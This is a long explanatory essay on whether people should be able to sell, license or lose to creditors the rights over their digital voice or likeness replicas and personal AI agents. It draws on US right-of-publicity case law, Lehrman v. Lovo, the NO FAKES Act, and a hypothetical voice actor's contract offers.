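# Should Rights over One's Digital Replica or Personal AI Agent Be Inalienable?

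## What would it mean for these rights to be inalienable?

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for a particular person, using that person's data, accounts or authority. A right is inalienable when the law bars its transfer. The law may bar sale, gift, inheritance and seizure by creditors, or only some of these.

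In the United States, the main right at stake is the right of publicity, which lets people stop others from using their name, likeness or voice without permission, usually for commercial ends. More than half of the states recognised it when the law professor Jennifer Rothman surveyed the field in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012). Civil-law countries have a counterpart, the personality right, which treats control of name, image and voice as part of the person. Contracts that hand over such control predate the current technology. Rothman describes aspiring musicians, actors and models who signed long or even perpetual transfers of their publicity rights, and reality-show contestants who did so as a condition of taking part.

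### Voice clones and likeness models

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Most current systems start from a general speech model, a neural network that has learned from many speakers how to turn text into sound. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was trained on 6.1 million hours of speech and released to the public. To clone a voice, the user gives the model either a short recording (the reference clips in training ran from 1 to 60 seconds) or a speaker embedding, a list of 192 numbers that a separate network computes from a recording. The model then reads any typed text aloud in that voice, without retraining and in real time on a phone. In the developers' tests, the embedding produced a closer match to the speaker than the recording did, scoring 81.2 out of 100 for similarity against 69.8.

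Voice cloning became easier when speaker embeddings let developers copy a new voice from seconds of audio without retraining a model, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Developers can still adapt a model to one speaker, which stores the voice in the model's own parameters rather than in a separate file. The method in *Beyond Fixed Targets* (2026) does this with only a single recording and its transcript. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), one small added layer and some further training were enough to make a video generator speak in a voice taken from a short clip.

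A likeness model is the trained software or stored data from which someone can generate new replicas of one person. It may be a set of adapted parameters or a list of 192 numbers. The underlying general speech model is not a likeness model of any particular person.

The small size of these files matters legally because a company can delete every recording of an actor and still have a copy of her voice. The embedding in *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026), a list of 2,048 numbers, captured nearly all of the wanted characteristics of a speaker, along with unwanted details such as background noise and the exact words of the clip. A company can also edit an embedding. Clark and colleagues changed the apparent age, gender and texture of a voice this way. With enough changes, the result is no longer a replica of an identifiable person.

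### Personal AI agents

Personal agents also have two parts. A general language model does the reasoning, and a layer of stored material makes it one person's agent. This layer contains long-term memories, settings and records of past tool use, which the software loads into the model's working text at each session. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) treats this persistent layer as the defining feature of such systems. The agent can rewrite these files, so the layer fits its user more closely over time.

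An agent differs from a well-informed chatbot in that it acts. *nanoMuse* (2026), which presents an open-source agent, describes a standing representative that works under the person's name and on their accounts, and that takes actions nobody can undo, such as sending, paying, deleting and signing. It proposes keeping the agent's memory in plain files that the person can correct, delete or move to another agent. Commercial products differ in how much they leave to the user. Among those covered in *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), Muse asks permission before it sends a message or buys something, while the makers of Cue envisage agents with their own email, phone, computer and wallet, within limits that the user sets.

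The agent's power to do any of this comes from the user. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls this authority derivative, meaning that the agent has no right of its own to enter a platform, only the account holder's permission to do there what she could do herself. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) relies on the same feature of delegation, but also makes the more contested claim that there should be a strong presumption against platforms blocking such agents.

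A single system can also be both a replica and an agent. *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas* (Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick, 2026) discusses systems that emulate a real person's knowledge, personality or style of communication. Such a system is both a digital replica and a personal agent if it has a cloned voice and access to a calendar.

It follows that "owning your replica" could refer to any of six things, and different people may hold each of them.

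| Thing | What it is for a voice actor | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity right | The legal power to permit or forbid imitations of her voice | The actor, or a buyer where the law allows sale |
| Recordings | Her studio sessions | Often the producer who paid for them |
| Likeness model | The voice embedding or the adapted speech model | The company that made it |
| Finished output | An audiobook in her cloned voice | The publisher |
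| Agent's memory | Notes on her clients, rates and habits | The agent service, or the actor if the files are hers |
| Accounts and authority | Her email login; the power to accept a booking | The actor, who lends them |

In creative industries, the owner of the replica right often does not own the copyright in the work that contains the replica, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Making the replica right inalienable would not by itself stop anyone from selling recordings, likeness models or audiobooks.

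### How a right changes hands

An assignment transfers ownership of the right, so the new owner controls it from then on and can exclude even the person it came from. A licence is permission to use a right that the licensor still owns, and the parties can limit it by time or purpose. The owner may give the same permission to others unless the licence is exclusive, in which case only the licensee may use the right. With a waiver, the owner keeps the right but promises not to enforce it against a given use, as a passer-by does when signing a release for a film crew.

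Assignment and licence are very different in law but can be similar in practice. As Rothman points out, a perpetual exclusive licence gives the licensee much the same control as a sale would. Any bar on assignment has to address such licences, or lawyers will avoid it by relabelling assignments as licences.

A right can also pass to someone else without a sale. In an involuntary transfer, a court or statute reassigns the right, typically to a creditor or a divorcing spouse. In inheritance, the right passes to heirs or to whomever the will names after the holder dies.

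Once a right can move by any of these routes, its owner may not be the person whose voice it covers. Rothman calls the owner the publicity-holder and the person the identity-holder. In her example, if the musician Prince had assigned his right of publicity to his label, Warner Brothers would have become the publicity-holder, but Prince would have remained the identity-holder because a person's identity can't be transferred. Courts and scholars had often assumed that the two have the same interests. Rothman, who argues for limits on transfer, disagrees. Her terms are also useful to defenders of free sale, who need to distinguish the same two parties.

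### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) provides the standard legal framework for these choices. It starts with the entitlement, meaning the law's decision about which side prevails when interests conflict. If the law decides that an actor, and not the studio that wants to imitate her, controls her cloned voice, it must still decide how to protect that control.

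Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price she accepts. A studio could not clone an actor unless they agreed on a price. Under a liability rule, an outsider may take or destroy the entitlement as long as he pays a value that a public body sets. For example, a statute could let any studio clone any actor for a fee set by a tribunal, and the actor would be paid but could not refuse. Under a rule of inalienability, the law forbids the transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. If an actor agreed to sell a studio her voice right permanently, a court would not enforce the contract.

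One entitlement can fall under all three rules. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a house against a private buyer, a liability rule protects it against a government that takes it for public use, and the house is inalienable while its owner is drunk or incompetent. All three rules could also apply to an actor's voice, with a bar on transfer that ends, for example, when she turns eighteen.

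Law & Liberty's *What Use Is an "Inalienable" Right?* explains that an inalienable right is one its owner cannot give away. People often misread the word to mean that nobody can take the right away. An inalienable right therefore still needs one of the other two rules to protect it against strangers. If a fraudster clones the actor's voice without asking, a court still has to choose between ordering him to stop and making him pay.

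Calabresi and Melamed also listed reasons why a society might forbid a sale. The sale may harm third parties who cannot practically pay to prevent it. It may distress onlookers, as the sale of a kidney or a person's freedom would; they call such harms moralisms. People may want to bind themselves against a later temptation, like Ulysses at the mast. Lawmakers may think they know better than the seller, as they do with children. A ban also shifts wealth, so its supporters may have an unstated interest in it. These reasons support bans of different scope. Worry about children supports an age limit, whereas harm to third parties could justify banning sales by well-advised adults too.

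### Degrees of inalienability

Calabresi and Melamed's definition centres on sales. In 1985 Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, proposed a much wider one, which Rothman quotes: "any restriction on the transferability, ownership, or use of an entitlement". Writers still disagree about whether the term covers involuntary transfers. Rothman counts protection against them, including protection against creditors, as a form of inalienability, while the property theorist Margaret Jane Radin would keep the word for limits on what owners do by choice. The wider usage suits replicas better, because an actor who cannot sell the rights to her voice but can lose them in bankruptcy lacks some of the protection that the word suggests.

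On the wide definition almost every right is inalienable to some extent, and the useful question is how far. Alienability is "not a binary switch", in the phrase of Fennell (2009), in *Adjusting Alienability*, and outright bans are rare. She had domain names, event tickets and water rights in mind, not voices, but the tools she lists carry over easily:

- A procedural condition: the sale of a voice right is valid only if the actor has signed a separate document.
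- A holding period: the buyer must keep the right for some years before reselling it, which discourages people who buy only to resell.
- A limit on price. At the extreme the price must be zero, so that the actor could give the right to her daughter but not sell it to a studio. Radin's name for this is market-inalienability.
- A termination right that no contract can remove. American copyright law already lets authors cancel certain grants at set times, whatever they signed.
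- A share of later proceeds that the seller cannot sign away, like the resale royalty that some countries give to visual artists.
- A complete ban on transfer.

A legislature can also set a separate rule for each way a right can be transferred or lost. It could let actors sell their voice rights but forbid creditors to seize them, or forbid sale but allow inheritance. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended a middle course, in which people could license their replica rights but not assign them, and licences outside collective bargaining would run for a fairly short term, such as five or ten years.

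### One voice actor, four offers

Ruth Calder, a hypothetical voice actor, narrates audiobooks and records advertisements. She receives four offers in a state whose courts would enforce all of them.

Under offer (a), a permanent assignment, an audio company pays Ruth a lump sum and becomes the publicity-holder. It can license her voice clone to anybody, resell the right, and refuse to let Ruth clone her own voice. If the assignment is broad enough, the company can also stop her from recording an advertisement in person; Rothman raises the same possibility for college athletes who sign away all rights in their identities. Ruth keeps the money, her accounts, and any copyrights that the contract does not mention. Her heirs do not inherit the right, because she no longer has it.

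Offer (b) is a ten-year exclusive licence to the same company. Ruth still owns the right, but for ten years she cannot license a competitor or, unless the contract makes an exception, use a clone of herself. Under the Copyright Office's proposal, the end of a licence would bar only new uses, so the audiobooks the company had already made would stay on sale. The end of the licence also does not erase the embedding of her voice from the company's servers, so Ruth needs a clause that requires deletion and a way to check that the company has complied.

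Offer (c) is a non-exclusive licence for one video game. She can license her voice to a rival studio the same week, and she can object if the clone appears in a sequel. The studio owns the game, and it keeps the embedding unless the contract requires deletion.

In offer (d), an agent service charges Ruth a monthly fee for an AI agent that answers her clients by email and telephone in her voice, quotes her rates and accepts bookings. She gives two permissions, a licence to imitate her and an authority to act for her. Under agency law she is the principal, and the bookings that the agent accepts within its authority bind her. Ruth keeps the identity right and her accounts, and she can withdraw the agent's authority by cancelling. It is less clear whether she keeps the agent's memory, because the service may hold years of notes on her clients in a form that no other agent can read.

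A ban on assignment would stop offer (a) but not the other three. A five-year cap on exclusive licences would halve the length of (b). Protection from creditors would help Ruth under (b), (c) and (d), where she still owns something they could seize. Under (a), the company's creditors could end up with her voice if the company failed. Even a complete ban on transfer would allow the agent service, because Ruth transfers no ownership. If she needs protection there, it would have to be a right to leave and take the agent's memory with her.

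## How have American courts treated the sale or seizure of a person's identity rights?

When people choose to give up their identity rights, American courts come close to enforcing whatever they sign, although fewer courts have ruled on this than textbooks suggest. Judges have mostly refused, however, to give creditors or divorcing spouses control of those rights.

### From privacy to property

American courts first treated the problem as one of privacy. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), a flour company had put a young woman's portrait on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. New York's highest court held that she had no remedy because the law recognised no right of privacy. The decision was unpopular, and in 1903 the state legislature made it unlawful to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. It later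 added voice. The statute, now sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, governs voice clones.

Georgia's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion without a statute. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), it recognised a right of privacy and let an artist sue an insurer that had run his photograph in a newspaper advertisement beside an invented testimonial.

Famous people could also bring these privacy claims, even when their loss was mainly commercial, according to *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn* (Rothman, 2019). But nobody could transfer the right. A ballplayer who let a company print his picture gave it only a waiver, which the company could not enforce against a competitor.

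In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), two gum companies fought over the right to use players' pictures on baseball cards. Haelan had exclusive permission from a number of players, some of whom then signed with Topps as well. Topps argued that a privacy right is personal, so Haelan owned nothing it could sue on. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed, holding that a person also has a "right of publicity" in the commercial value of his picture, and that a company with an exclusive grant of that right can enforce it against rivals. The court reasoned that famous people would earn nothing from their images without exclusive grants.

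Rothman thinks this reasoning was wrong and that later writers misread the case. No player was a party to it. Companies already paid players for their pictures before the ruling, and Rothman notes that the players signed with several companies and ignored the exclusivity clauses. Haelan also had another remedy, since it won an injunction against Topps in a related case for interfering with its contracts. The new right served the gum company and could be used against the players, because whoever owns a player's right can keep him off other companies' cards. The best-known early article in favour of the right was published in 1954 by Melville Nimmer, then a lawyer for Paramount Pictures. He wanted the right to cover animals too, which would let a studio that owned the rights to a dog like Lassie collect royalties.

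This history is convincing about who gained, but less so as proof that a transferable right was unnecessary. An interference claim generally works only against a rival who knowingly induces someone to break a contract, while a property right also binds a company that has never heard of the contract. Even so, a legislature could let exclusive licensees sue outsiders without letting anyone buy the right outright.

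Free sale became the standard rule. J. Thomas McCarthy's leading treatise states that free assignability "has never been seriously questioned". The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of American law, describes the interest as "freely assignable to others". Georgia's Supreme Court went furthest in 1982, holding in a case about plastic busts of Martin Luther King, Jr. that a right of publicity "could hardly be called a 'right'" if its owner could not assign it.

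When Rothman compared the rule with state law in 2012, it looked much less settled. Nebraska's statute forbade transfer. People most often sign assignments of these rights in New York and California. In New York, some courts and commentators had concluded that a right found in a privacy statute must be personal, yet in 1993 an appeals court rejected a model's claim because he had assigned his rights to his agent. California's statute expressly allowed the transfer of a dead person's rights but didn't address the living, and no court there had directly decided the question. In Ohio and Pennsylvania, the wording of the statutes suggested that the identity-holder might still be able to sue after a transfer, or to object to a suit by the new owner.

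### Creditors, trustees and spouses

If the right of publicity were ordinary property, creditors could take it. A civil jury found O.J. Simpson, the former football star, liable for the deaths of Ronald Goldman and Nicole Brown Simpson, and Simpson vowed never to pay the $33.5 million judgment. Goldman's family asked a California court to transfer Simpson's right of publicity to them.

In *Goldman v. Simpson* (2006), the court refused to transfer Simpson's publicity rights to the Goldman family. It relied on an earlier California ruling that the right to exploit one's name and likeness is personal, and it compared a forced transfer to "involuntary servitude". The transfer would have given the family the same powers over Simpson that the audio company gets over Ruth under offer (a). Rothman points out that the family could even have blocked some of his public appearances. The family did obtain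 the copyright in his book, *If I Did It*, and published it with the "If" in very small type on the cover and a new subtitle, *Confessions of the Killer*.

The decision carries limited weight because it came from a trial court and binds no other judge, although it was the only ruling directly on the point that Rothman could find. Its reasoning also concerns control, while a creditor mainly wants money. A court could let a debtor keep control of his likeness and still let creditors collect what he earns from it, without contradicting the servitude argument. That argument is also awkward for voluntary sales, because a buyer gets the same power over the seller's public life that the Goldmans asked for, though with the seller's consent.

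Bankruptcy raises the same issue because federal law gathers nearly all of a bankrupt person's property, routinely including patents and copyrights, into an estate from which creditors are paid. The law professors Melissa Jacoby and Diane Zimmerman argued in 2002 that publicity rights should be included too, but by 2012 no court had agreed. In one Texas case, the judge treated a debtor's failure to list his publicity right among his assets as a sign of fraud, but did not value the right or give it to anyone. Debtors with publicity rights have to declare them, although no court has yet let a creditor take one. Illinois avoided the problem with a statute that makes its publicity right transferable property but bars creditors from taking it.

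Divorce courts came closer to dividing the right of publicity. In *Elkus v. Elkus* (1991), a New York appeals court held that the opera singer Frederica von Stade's career and celebrity status were marital property to the extent that her husband's coaching and other efforts had increased their value. A New Jersey court took a similar view of the comedian Joe Piscopo's fame. Both decisions extended an approach judges already used for lawyers' practices, so Rothman doubts that they concerned the right of publicity at all.

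By Rothman's account, none of these courts finally awarded the former spouse a share of the money, because the judges could not put a reliable figure on it, although the rulings are sometimes read as granting a share without control. No court let a former spouse license the celebrity's image or ordered a sale to split the proceeds, as courts do with houses. California judges, by contrast, have forced a divorcing inventor to assign a patent and treated the copyright in books written during a marriage as jointly owned. New York abandoned the *Elkus* approach in 2015, when its legislature removed celebrity goodwill from the property that divorce courts divide.

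### What people have signed away

Courts have been much less protective when the identity-holder, or a parent, signed an agreement. Brooke Shields was ten when she posed nude in a bathtub for the photographer Garry Gross. Her mother had signed releases that placed no limit on how he could use the pictures. As a teenager, Shields tried to cancel them. The common law often lets people cancel contracts made in childhood, but in *Shields v. Gross* (1983) New York's highest court held that the privacy statute had replaced that rule. A parent could give the written consent that the statute required, and the child could not revoke it. A lower court's order still barred Gross from using the pictures in pornographic publications, but he faced no other restriction. Rothman points out that Shields had even needed permission to print the photographs in her own autobiography.

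A federal appeals court reached a similar result in 1986, after *Hustler* magazine republished nude photographs of children whose parents had signed releases. The consent in both cases covered particular pictures, whereas a parent who assigned a child's whole right of publicity would give up control of future images, which today would include digital replicas.

Adults have also granted broader rights than they expected. The baseball player Orlando Cepeda gave a company exclusive rights to use his name and image on sporting goods. In 1968 a court held that the company could therefore authorise a meat processor to use them in an advertisement, even though he objected.

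The college athletes' cases involved many more people and much broader claims. Former players, including basketball player Ed O'Bannon, sued the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs college sport, and the video-game maker Electronic Arts over games that used their identities. They alleged that they had to give up all commercial rights in their images permanently to play. The NCAA claimed perpetual rights under the players' releases, although Rothman thought the forms she had seen granted much less.

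She worried about what would follow if a court accepted such a claim in full. The National Football League requires its players to license or waive their publicity rights, at least for promotion and broadcasts. An athlete who had already transferred all of his rights to the NCAA would need its permission to do that, so the NCAA could keep him out of professional football. The NCAA had never tried this, but granting exclusive rights in one contract can prevent a person from entering another. *American Idol*, for example, barred contestants who had an existing agreement over their name, voice or likeness. The video-game claims ended in settlements, and O'Bannon's own case was decided under antitrust law, so neither resolved how far a release can reach.

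Ordinary contract law offers some protection against such deals, because a judge can refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms or set aside an agreement obtained by fraud or threats. Rothman found that these arguments had rarely succeeded against transfers of publicity rights. McCarthy, who accepts free assignment, expects courts to intervene under contract law only where the consent itself was flawed. An athlete who read the release and signed it because he wanted to play would get little help from these rules.

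### The actor and the character

Two parties can each have a claim to the same face without either having bought the other's right. Host International ran airport bars modelled on the television comedy *Cheers* under a licence from Paramount, the copyright owner. It installed mechanical figures based on the characters Norm and Cliff, and the actors who had played them, George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, sued.

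Host argued that the figures represented Paramount's characters, which Host had paid to use. A trial judge compared the figures with the actors, saw no real likeness and dismissed the case. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed the dismissal in *Wendt v. Host International* (1997). It held that actors do not lose the right to control the commercial use of their own features by playing a fictional character, and that a jury should decide whether the figures looked like Wendt and Ratzenberger. Judge Alex Kozinski objected when the court declined to rehear the case. He argued that any portrayal of Norm is bound to resemble Wendt to some degree, so the ruling gave the actors a veto over a copyright they did not own. The parties later settled.

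Kozinski's worry is serious for film studios, which can now generate a character's face instead of building a robot. A studio that can buy the actor's identity right in the original contract never faces the actor's veto. Where the law bars that purchase, the studio needs a licence broad enough to cover its later plans, or it must ask the actor for permission again.

### Cloned voices: *Lehrman v. Lovo*

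The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400, respectively. According to the complaint, the anonymous buyers were an employee and a co-founder of Lovo, which sells synthetic voice-overs. Lehrman's buyer promised the recordings were for research only. Sage's buyer told her they were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They later discovered that Lovo was selling clones of both their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

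In July 2025, J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The Fiverr messages plausibly set binding limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Goes ahead | "Voice" in the statute includes a digital clone |
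| New York consumer protection law | Goes ahead | Lovo allegedly promised subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
| Copyright: Sage's recording in Lovo's promotions | Goes ahead | Lovo allegedly played part of the actual recording |
| Copyright: training the software | Dismissed, but the actors could amend | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: speech made by the clones | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sounds |
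| Copyright: Lovo's part in its customers' use | Dismissed | The complaint showed no copying by customers |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who made it |
| Federal false advertising | Dismissed | The federal statute does not cover false claims about licences |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
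| Conversion, unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces these claims |

The copyright rulings matter most to someone in Ruth's position. She could own the copyright in every recording she has made and still be unable to use it against a clone that reads new text. Her protection would have to come from her identity right or a contract.

In New York, that identity right comes from the statute that followed *Roberson*. Lovo pointed out that the legislature had expressly covered digital replicas of dead people in 2021, and argued that it must have meant to leave out the living. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait, so living people needed no amendment. The actors had one year to sue from first publication. A new publication restarts that period, and Oetken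 thought it plausible that a clone restarts it by continuing to produce new speech.

Oetken discussed trademark law, which lets a person assign rights even in a name or likeness, and gave two examples of where this can lead. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later used it against his granddaughter when she traded on his name and likeness. In the other case, a judge ordered a social-media influencer to hand control of her accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, though an appeals court later set aside part of the ruling. Oetken thought such cases showed the danger of "exclusive, perpetual, and transferable rights in identity attributes".

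He added a hypothetical about a newcomer to the profession who happens to sound like Lehrman or Sage. If a voice were protected as a trademark just because it is recognisable, Lehrman or Sage could sue the newcomer, since trademark law does not require intent to copy. A company that had bought the trademark could presumably do the same. These passages explain why Oetken kept trademark protection narrow, but they do not cover whether a New Yorker can sell the right under sections 50 and 51, which the case did not raise.

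The actors' position also depended heavily on what they had asked before delivering the recordings. Fiverr's standard terms let buyers use voice-overs for any purpose except commercials and broadcast advertising, unless they paid for broader rights. Lehrman and Sage had each obtained promises of narrower use by message. The New York statute forbids only use without written consent, so a release that clearly covered cloning would probably have defeated their identity claim.

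In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the training claim. The actors replied in *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025) that they had now adequately alleged copying during training. Lovo responded in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the new version was "conclusory, speculative" and still unclear about which rights the company had allegedly infringed.

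Other voice cases are also at an early stage. David Greene, a former host at the American broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over a voice in its NotebookLM product. In October 2026 a California judge rejected Google's argument that his complaint stated no valid claim, according to Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026). Google and Meta have also asked federal judges to dismiss suits by audiobook narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

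The musician Jason Isbell and several others have brought a proposed class action against the AI music company Suno (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). They object that users can type in an artist's name and get songs and cover art that evoke the artist. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that a judge has let the case continue.

These plaintiffs all object to use without permission, so their cases will show how strong the right is against outsiders, not whether its owner can sell it. Two further suits against Suno show who may end up suing once rights have changed hands. The owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights are seeking hundreds of millions of dollars over the imitation of the artists' voices, images and likenesses, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

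### Does calling the right "property" settle the matter?

Lawyers have long argued over whether the right of publicity is a property right or a privacy right. They usually assume that an owner could sell a property right and creditors could seize it, while a privacy right would stay with the person. Rothman considers this debate a distraction, because classifying the right as property would not settle whether it should be fully transferable.

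The law treats many things as property even though their owners cannot freely sell or lose them. A business can sell a trademark only together with its goodwill, the reputation that the mark stands for. Someone who goes bankrupt can often keep a home, a car and a pension, though all three are property. Rothman found that some early judges described the privacy right as property while treating it as inseparable from the person.

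Classifying an identity right as a privacy right does not reliably prevent its permanent loss either. Shields sued under New York's privacy statute, but the court held her to a consent her mother had signed when Shields was ten. A right that in theory cannot be sold can still be lost permanently through a release, so protecting people from that loss requires regulating consents as well as sales.

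When a legislature hasn't specified whether creditors can take the right, its label still matters. If a state statute defines the right as "property", a bankruptcy judge has a reason to include it in the estate unless an exception applies. The court in *Goldman v. Simpson* refused to transfer the right to a creditor, partly because California judges had called it "personal". A legislature can remove the doubt by exempting the right from creditors' claims, as Illinois did.

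## What do the new American replica laws let people sign away?

Current state laws do little to stop a living person from selling the rights to their digital replica outright. The newest ones void only vague contract terms, and only when the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would ban outright sale during a person's lifetime but let a company hold exclusive control of their replica for ten years at a time.

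### Where the federal bill stands

NO FAKES is short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe. Members of both houses introduced the current version of the bill on 20 May 2026. The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts it as the fourth version in about three years, including a 2023 discussion draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The vote was unanimous, as Senator Chris Coons, a lead sponsor, noted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*.

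The full Senate has not passed it. On 30 September Blackburn, the other lead sponsor, asked for unanimous consent, which skips the formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He cited concerns about free speech, not the transfer rules. He blocked a second attempt on 17 November. Four days later Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still calling on Congress to act, according to Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

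### What the bill counts as a replica

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the committee reported it on 24 June, contains two complete texts. The committee struck out the bill as introduced and replaced it with a substitute drafted by Coons and Blackburn, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The two texts look nearly identical, but some of the differences directly affect what a person can sign away.

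Both define a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must appear in a recording, image, film or transmission of a performance that the person never gave, or of one that she did give but whose fundamental character someone has materially altered. Ordinary remixing and remastering authorised by the copyright holder do not count, so a publisher that owns Ruth Calder's studio sessions can clean up and reissue them without her permission.

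The definition covers only sound and appearance. A system that writes emails in Ruth's style or predicts which jobs she would turn down falls outside it, however faithful the imitation, unless it also speaks in her cloned voice.

It is less clear how the bill applies to a likeness model. The embedding of Ruth's voice is a list of 192 numbers that nobody can hear, so it is not itself a replica. A separate provision makes it unlawful to offer the public a product designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of a specific person. That would cover a website selling her embedding to strangers, but not a company that only keeps the embedding on its own servers, because both kinds of violation in the bill involve making something available to the public.

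### The ban on sale and seizure

The 2026 U.S. Senate bill calls the replica right a property right but makes it "not assignable during the life of the individual". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Comparison of NO FAKES bill, U.S. Copyright Office recommendation* (2024) lists the same ban in that year's bill. C-IP2, a centre for intellectual property policy at George Mason University, described the right in a version before 2026 as "inalienable", although people could license it.

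The substitute adds protection against involuntary transfer "by means of bankruptcy, levy, lien enforcement, court order, or other legal process". A levy is the seizure of a debtor's property to pay a judgment. The bill as introduced lacked this language, so a bankruptcy trustee could have argued that "not assignable" restrained only the person herself. The addition would make every American court follow, at least for replicas, the rule that a single trial judge adopted in O.J. Simpson's case. The protection against transfer by "court order" would also prevent a divorce judge from awarding the right to a spouse.

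Creditors could probably still collect licence fees that Ruth has already earned, because the ban protects the right to authorise replicas and has no exemption for those fees. This seems sensible, since she keeps control of her voice but can't shelter income from people she owes.

The ban also does not cover transfers by the licensee. If an audio company with an exclusive licence fails, or a competitor buys it, nothing in the bill stops the licence from passing to the new owner. Ruth would still own her right, but a business she had never dealt with could be using her voice. To prevent this, she would need a term in the licence that forbids such a transfer, and even that might not bind a bankruptcy court.

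### What a licence can contain

While the person is alive, a licence may be exclusive or non-exclusive, and it is valid "only to the extent" that it lasts no more than ten years. Under that wording, a company that obtains a thirty-year licence would keep the first ten years, so a drafter loses nothing by asking for too much. But a licence fails altogether unless it is in writing, carries the right signature and includes a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses".

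The bill as introduced let an authorised representative sign for a living adult, so a manager with a general power of attorney could have licensed a singer's voice for ten years without showing her the contract. The substitute requires the signature of "the applicable individual". This closes a serious loophole but, read literally, it also prevents a guardian from licensing the voice of an adult who can no longer sign.

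The signature rule could also matter for sublicences. Under the bill, "right holders" include anyone who has acquired the power to authorise uses, including through a licence, and right holders can grant licences. Read literally, the bill would require Ruth's own signature on each of those further licences while she is alive, so she could veto any sublicence. Licensees would reply that she approved sublicensing when she signed the first contract. The wording favours Ruth, but a court might doubt that Congress meant to give her so much power through a signature requirement.

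"Reasonably specific" has no definition. A clause allowing any use in any medium should fail, while one allowing "narration of commercially published audiobooks in English" should pass, even though it covers thousands of books that Ruth might dislike. Most contracts will fall between the two, and companies will push for the widest wording they expect a judge to accept.

Children get more protection. A parent can still sign a licence for a child under eighteen, but it needs a court's approval, lasts at most five years and ends on the child's eighteenth birthday. If Brooke Shields's mother had licensed a replica of her under these rules, the licence would have ended by the time Shields turned eighteen. The bill would not cover the photographs Shields fought over, because a real photograph is not a replica.

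These licence rules do not apply where a collective agreement that addresses digital replicas governs the licence. The exemption sets no minimum terms for such an agreement. It removes the ten-year cap and the special rules for children, but the ban on assignment still applies.

The bill also imposes liability for conduct under a licence or contract only if the parties signed it after enactment. It therefore would not release an actor from a perpetual licence granted in 2024, and companies have a reason to get broad licences signed before the bill passes.

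### Does control really end after ten years?

A replica made and authorised under a licence "may continue to be utilized" after the licence ends, as long as the use fits the licence's terms. This makes sense for films, because a studio would have little reason to pay for a replica if it had to withdraw the whole film ten years later.

Synthetic speech is different because a company can make so much of it so quickly. The small model that Clark and colleagues described produces speech in real time on a phone. One phone running nonstop through the tenth year of a licence would generate 8,760 hours of speech, enough for 876 ten-hour audiobooks. If the licence permitted later release, the company could arguably store those books and publish them over the following decades. Ruth could prevent this with a clause limiting the licence to works published before its end date, but the bill does not supply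 one.

The bill does not limit renewal either. Ruth and the company could sign a new ten-year licence in 2037 and another in 2047. This is mostly unobjectionable, because she decides again each time, and by 2037 she will know how much her clone earns.

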